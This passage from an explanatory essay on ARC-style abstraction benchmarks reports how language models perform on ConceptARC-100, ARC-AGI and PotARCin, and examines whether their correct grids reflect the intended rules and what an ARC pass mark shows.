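Each task had ten test inputs, so the team could also check whether a model that solved one input solved the others. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

Both figures differ from what an average of 63.5% would suggest. If every answer had an independent 63.5% chance of being right, the model would get at least one input right in practically every task, and all ten right in about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰). Its correct answers are instead concentrated in certain tasks, so it gets all ten right in far more tasks than this, and all ten wrong in more tasks too.

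Most of this bunching must come from differences between tasks within a concept, rather than differences between concepts. If all the inputs for a concept were equally hard, with an 83% chance of success for Center, 33% for Count and so on, the model would solve all ten inputs in about 4% of tasks. The 83% score on Center is therefore an average over some tasks that the model can do reliably and others that it can't, and the score doesn't show which are which.

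In the remaining 70% of tasks, the model solved some inputs and failed others. It may have found a rule that works only for some grids, or found the right rule but made slips in drawing the answer. The team reads the result as a failure to apply rules consistently, which covers both possibilities. But getting all ten inputs right is a strict standard. A solver who knew every rule and drew 91% of the grids correctly, with slips at random, would meet it in only 39% of tasks. Human scores would again be a useful comparison, since people make careless errors too.

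Flawed tasks might explain some of the failures, but they can't be the main cause. For 69% of the tasks, each of the ten inputs was answered correctly by at least one model.

Another experiment shows how much the scores depend on training. The team trained a small image-processing network called VARC from scratch on the benchmark's own examples. With three examples per task, VARC solved 18% of the test inputs and got all ten inputs right in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples per task, it solved 77% of the inputs and got all ten right in 58% of tasks, more than any of the language models. VARC has about 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Qwen3.5-27B has 27 billion.

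The extra examples came from the same small programs as the test inputs, so for VARC the benchmark had become an ordinary IID test. VARC could learn each rule from many examples instead of inferring it from three. The dataset is now public, and the same could happen to language models trained on this generator's output. A high score on ConceptARC-100 is good evidence that a system grasps a concept only if the system has not trained on such examples.

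### How the models group the tasks

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal states across tasks. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The team recorded this state just after the model had read a task's three examples. They then compared the state for a reference task with the states for two other tasks, one that shared a label with it and one that did not, and counted how often the state for the task with the shared label was closer. If the label made no difference, it would be closer 50% of the time.

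In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks with the same layout were closest together. In later layers, the action mattered most. At layer 39, tasks with the same action were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for tasks with the same concept and 57.7% for those with the same selector. So the model tended to group a task about recolouring objects inside a box with one about recolouring objects above a line, even though they belong to different concepts.

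Tasks with the same action may also look alike. When the team compared only tasks with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells, the figure for actions fell by less than two points, to 71.6%, so appearance explains little of the grouping at that layer.

The result is only a correlation, as the team acknowledges. They did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed, so they don't know whether the model uses this grouping when it solves a task. The grouping also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of "inside". A model could use that concept to choose the right objects even if the action has a larger effect on its overall state. Similarly, a person who understands "inside" might still sort the 1,600 puzzles by action, putting the recolouring puzzles in one pile and the deleting puzzles in another.

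## Whether a right answer shows the right rule, and what an ARC pass mark means

The ARC contests have a pass mark of 85%. The ARC Prize Foundation has run them since 2024, when it offered $600,000 to any program that beat the mark on 100 private tasks from ARC, by then renamed ARC-AGI-1. The best entry scored about 54%. Most people would probably have failed too, since Beger and colleagues cite a human average of 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

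In December 2024, after the contest had closed, Chollet and colleagues tested a preview version of OpenAI's model o3, which was not eligible for the prize, on a different set of 100 tasks. It scored 76% on its low-effort setting and 88% on its high-effort one. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". With 100 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval around 88% runs from 80% to 93%, so even this score does not firmly place the system above the pass mark.

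The foundation then moved the contest to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry of 2025 scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the foundation released the 2026 results on 4 December, that four teams had passed 85%, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Faisal also writes that passing 85% unlocked the grand prize. However, under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top score would win the grand prize in 2026 even if it was below 85%, because the set was being retired from the contest.

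The large commercial models score higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% and 93.8%.

All these figures count correct grids, but they do not show how many of those grids came from an unintended rule.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues gave ConceptARC's 480 test inputs to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for both its answer and its rule. They sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule matches the designers' idea, an unintended rule fits all the examples but uses some other pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

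In one task, several objects lie on a grid and the solver should delete the highest and the lowest. One human participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave essentially the same rule, so the team classed both as intended. Gemini's rule was to rank the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and delete the first two. This rule fitted every example by coincidence, so the team classed it as unintended. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which did not fit every example, so the team classed it as incorrect.

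Gemini's rule produced a wrong grid, so it would have failed under ordinary scoring. A similar rule passed in another task, where the input is a line of colours and the answer is the middle one. Claude and Gemini both looked for the digits that occurred least often and picked the second smallest, which gave the right answer even though it has nothing to do with the middle.

| | Right on first attempt | Right when allowed to run Python code | Share of those right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
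|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 60% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | not applicable | 7% |

The models' shares in the last column come from the runs with Python. In the run where o3 scored 77%, its share was 32%. So o3 was more accurate than people but relied on the intended rule less often.

The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers. If the unclassified rules were all unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resembled the rest, it would be 9%. The second assumption is more natural, since an unclear sentence from a paid participant is usually just badly written. The researchers also had no rules from people who answered wrongly.

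A ranking by accuracy also doesn't show how often each model stated the intended rule. With Python, o3 was 21 percentage points more accurate than Claude, but the team's published percentages imply that each model stated the intended rule for about 57% of all inputs. About half of o3's lead came from drawing the grid correctly more often when it had stated the intended rule, and the other half came from getting more right answers when it hadn't.

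### How far to trust the stated rules

Classifying a rule takes judgement. When four members of the team independently labelled the same 192 rules, pairs of labellers agreed on 85% of them on average. That level of agreement is good enough to support a 20-point gap between o3 and people, but not to rank o3 against Gemini.

A model might also state one rule and follow another. The team checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model drew, and on text it did in 92% to 98% of cases. Even then, a model could have found the answer in some other way and written a rule to fit it. A model's rule can also change between runs. When the team ran 48 of the inputs three times, each model's rule got the same label all three times on only about 55% of them. The percentages therefore describe how often a model uses each kind of rule, but are a poor guide to what it will do on a given puzzle.

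The largest difference in conditions is that people saw coloured pictures while the models read rows of digits. Someone who had to work from digits might also notice that the deleted objects had the lowest numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score on digit grids shows humanlike abstraction, and the objection does not support that claim.

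When the models did get pictures, their accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. With Python, o3 answered 29% of the inputs correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini answered 6% correctly and stated the intended rule for 24%, and Claude answered 7% correctly and stated it for 14%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. The RAVEN networks of 2022 may likewise have had the rule but misperceived the images.

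The rules the models stated also give some support to testing by concept. On text grids, about 30% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended on average, but the figure was 71% for Top and Bottom 3D and 52% for Clean Up. o3 also scored lowest on these two concepts, at 53% and 47%. In one Top and Bottom 3D task, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of a pile as the one whose colour filled the smallest part of its bounding box. That rule would have worked on all three of the task's test inputs, so more inputs of the same kind would not have exposed it, but a different task about overlapping shapes could.

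### Five uses of one rule

Reading hundreds of rules by hand is slow and open to dispute. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) replaced it with tests that a computer can mark. They reasoned that anyone who has worked out a rule can do more with it than draw one grid.

Suppose the rule is again to delete the top and bottom objects. The model sees the usual examples, and then has to use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

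- **Define:** write a Python program that carries out the rule on any suitable grid.
- **Classify:** look at five new pairs of grids and say which ones follow the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Generate:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Edit:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Invert:** start from a finished grid and supply an input that would lead to it, here by adding an object above the others and one below.

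The team ran five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks they made by hand. The table gives the percentage of tasks where each model produced the right grid in the ordinary test, and the percentage where it passed all five uses.

| | Right grid, ARC-AGI-1 | All five uses, ARC-AGI-1 | All five if passes were independent | Right grid, new tasks | All five uses, new tasks |
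|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 34 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 40 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 30 | 64 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 8 | 24 | 1 |

The three proprietary models (the first three in the table) drew the right grid on 84% to 89% of the public tasks. The five models each got all five uses right on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. Much of that drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A system with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all of them only 44% of the time (0.85⁵), which is close to GPT-5.4's 47%.

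The team therefore calculated how often each model would pass all five uses if its successes on them were unrelated. Every model did better than this, as expected when some tasks are easier than others. But a model cannot pass all five more often than it passes its worst one, which for GPT-5.4 was writing the program, at 74%. If GPT-5.4 had understood some rules and missed others, it would have passed all five on nearly 74% of tasks. It passed all five on 47%, which is closer to the 34% expected if its successes were unrelated, so it often used a rule correctly in one way and failed in another.

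Some of those failures are ordinary unreliability, which would also appear if someone asked the same kind of question five times. To measure this, the team took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of a single use. The difference is statistically significant but small, so testing different uses caught little that repeating one use would have missed. When the team leaves out the generating test, the difference almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%).

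Beger, Yi and Mitchell put more weight on cases where a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another use of the rule. On the public tasks, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time, which they take as evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so this figure is low almost by definition.

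The frequency of such errors is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published counts. After writing a program that worked on the task's own examples and test input, the models still misclassified 7% of individual pairs, and they failed in 16% of attempts to generate a pair and 10% of attempts at inverting. On the new tasks these rates were 19%, 40% and 30%, although the last two are based on only 128 cases each. A person who could write the program would presumably make fewer such errors, but nobody has measured this.

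The scores of 1% to 8% on new tasks need the most careful reading. The models already found those tasks hard, as the right-grid column shows, and requiring five passes pushes any low score towards zero. The team generally ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money. Effort clearly matters, because Claude's 38% on the public tasks fell to 22% when the team gave it no thinking budget. The team also had no formal human baseline. It kept a new task if at least one colleague could draw the right grid, sometimes after several attempts, and did not measure how people do on the five uses. Most people could not pass the first of these, since they cannot program.

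### The case for hidden tasks

Chollet argues that the hidden tasks already test generalisation. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience, and each ARC task requires a small new skill. A system that solves nine out of ten unseen tasks, each with its own rule, must have learned something that carries over from one task to another.

Beger and colleagues' results support this argument more strongly than their conclusions suggest. Their percentages for o3 on text grids with Python imply that the model produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it gave an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it gave an unintended one. An unintended rule fits the examples by luck and often fails on the test input.

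If the 55% also held for ARC, a system that made no other errors could use unintended rules on about a third of the tasks and still score 85%. To score 98.5%, it could use them on only about 3%. This calculation is rough, because ARC allows two attempts at each input and stronger models may find unintended rules that hold more often. Still, a system that barely passes at 85% could be using unintended rules on many more tasks than the best-scoring systems of late 2026.

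An unintended rule is not a mistake in logic, either. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and the designer's rule is special only because people find it natural. Beger and colleagues say they do not count unintended rules as incorrect. The reply in the ARC tradition is that a solver should prefer the simplest rule, but which rule is simplest depends on what the solver sees. For example, sorting colours by their digits is easy for a system that reads digits but meaningless to a person looking at colours.

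Some of these rules may generalise well. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini decided which cells to erase by checking whether they touched an empty region that ran to the edge of the grid. "Connected to the edge" is a sound definition of "outside" on a grid and would work for a box of any size or shape, though the team presents it as a stand-in for the real concept. Claude's rule about the pile of shapes, by contrast, would fail if the bottom shape filled more of its bounding box than the others. The label "unintended" covers both rules that are merely unfamiliar and rules that are fragile, and only new variations can separate them.

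### Three readings of a pass

On the most modest reading, a pass means that the system is good at working out a rule from a few pairs of grids and drawing the result. High scores on hidden tasks are direct evidence of this skill, and for current models the evidence is very strong. The remaining doubt is how much the skill depends on the way testers present the puzzles.

Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks, which leaves every puzzle logically the same. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to the digits in training, but rows of punctuation may also just be harder for it to read. Either way, the model kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1.

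The surrounding software can affect the score even more. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goals, Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the foundation's standard setup.

A stronger reading of an ARC score is that the system has mastered particular concepts. One score cannot establish this, although a very high one limits how many tasks about any concept the system can have failed. At 85%, a system could fail every task about containment if such tasks made up 15% of the set. At 98.5% it could not fail them all, but there would still be little evidence about each concept. For example, if five hidden tasks depended on containment and the system solved all five, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate on such tasks would extend down to 57%.

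Sets organised by concept provide far more cases. ConceptARC-100 showed that a model can solve at least one input in nearly every task yet solve all ten inputs in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. PotARCin adds different uses of the same rule, but it reports results by task rather than by concept, so they don't show which concepts a model handles poorly. The published results for both come from models that score well below the current leaders.

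The strongest reading of an ARC pass mark is that the system abstracts as people do. Chollet encouraged this reading in 2019 when he wrote that ARC can measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* makes a narrower claim, without the word "humanlike", that the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence". No number of correct grids can show that a system abstracts as people do, because the grids don't show how it found the answers.

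The rules that the 2025 models stated are evidence against assuming that their right answers came from the right rule. Those models used the intended rule less often than people did, and their rules referred more to cells, rows and values and less to objects and shapes. Beger and colleagues did not test any of the newer models, so we don't know whether a system that scores 98.5% still works this way. The answer matters most to people who work with such a system, because they can predict its mistakes more easily if it divides a scene into the same objects that they do.
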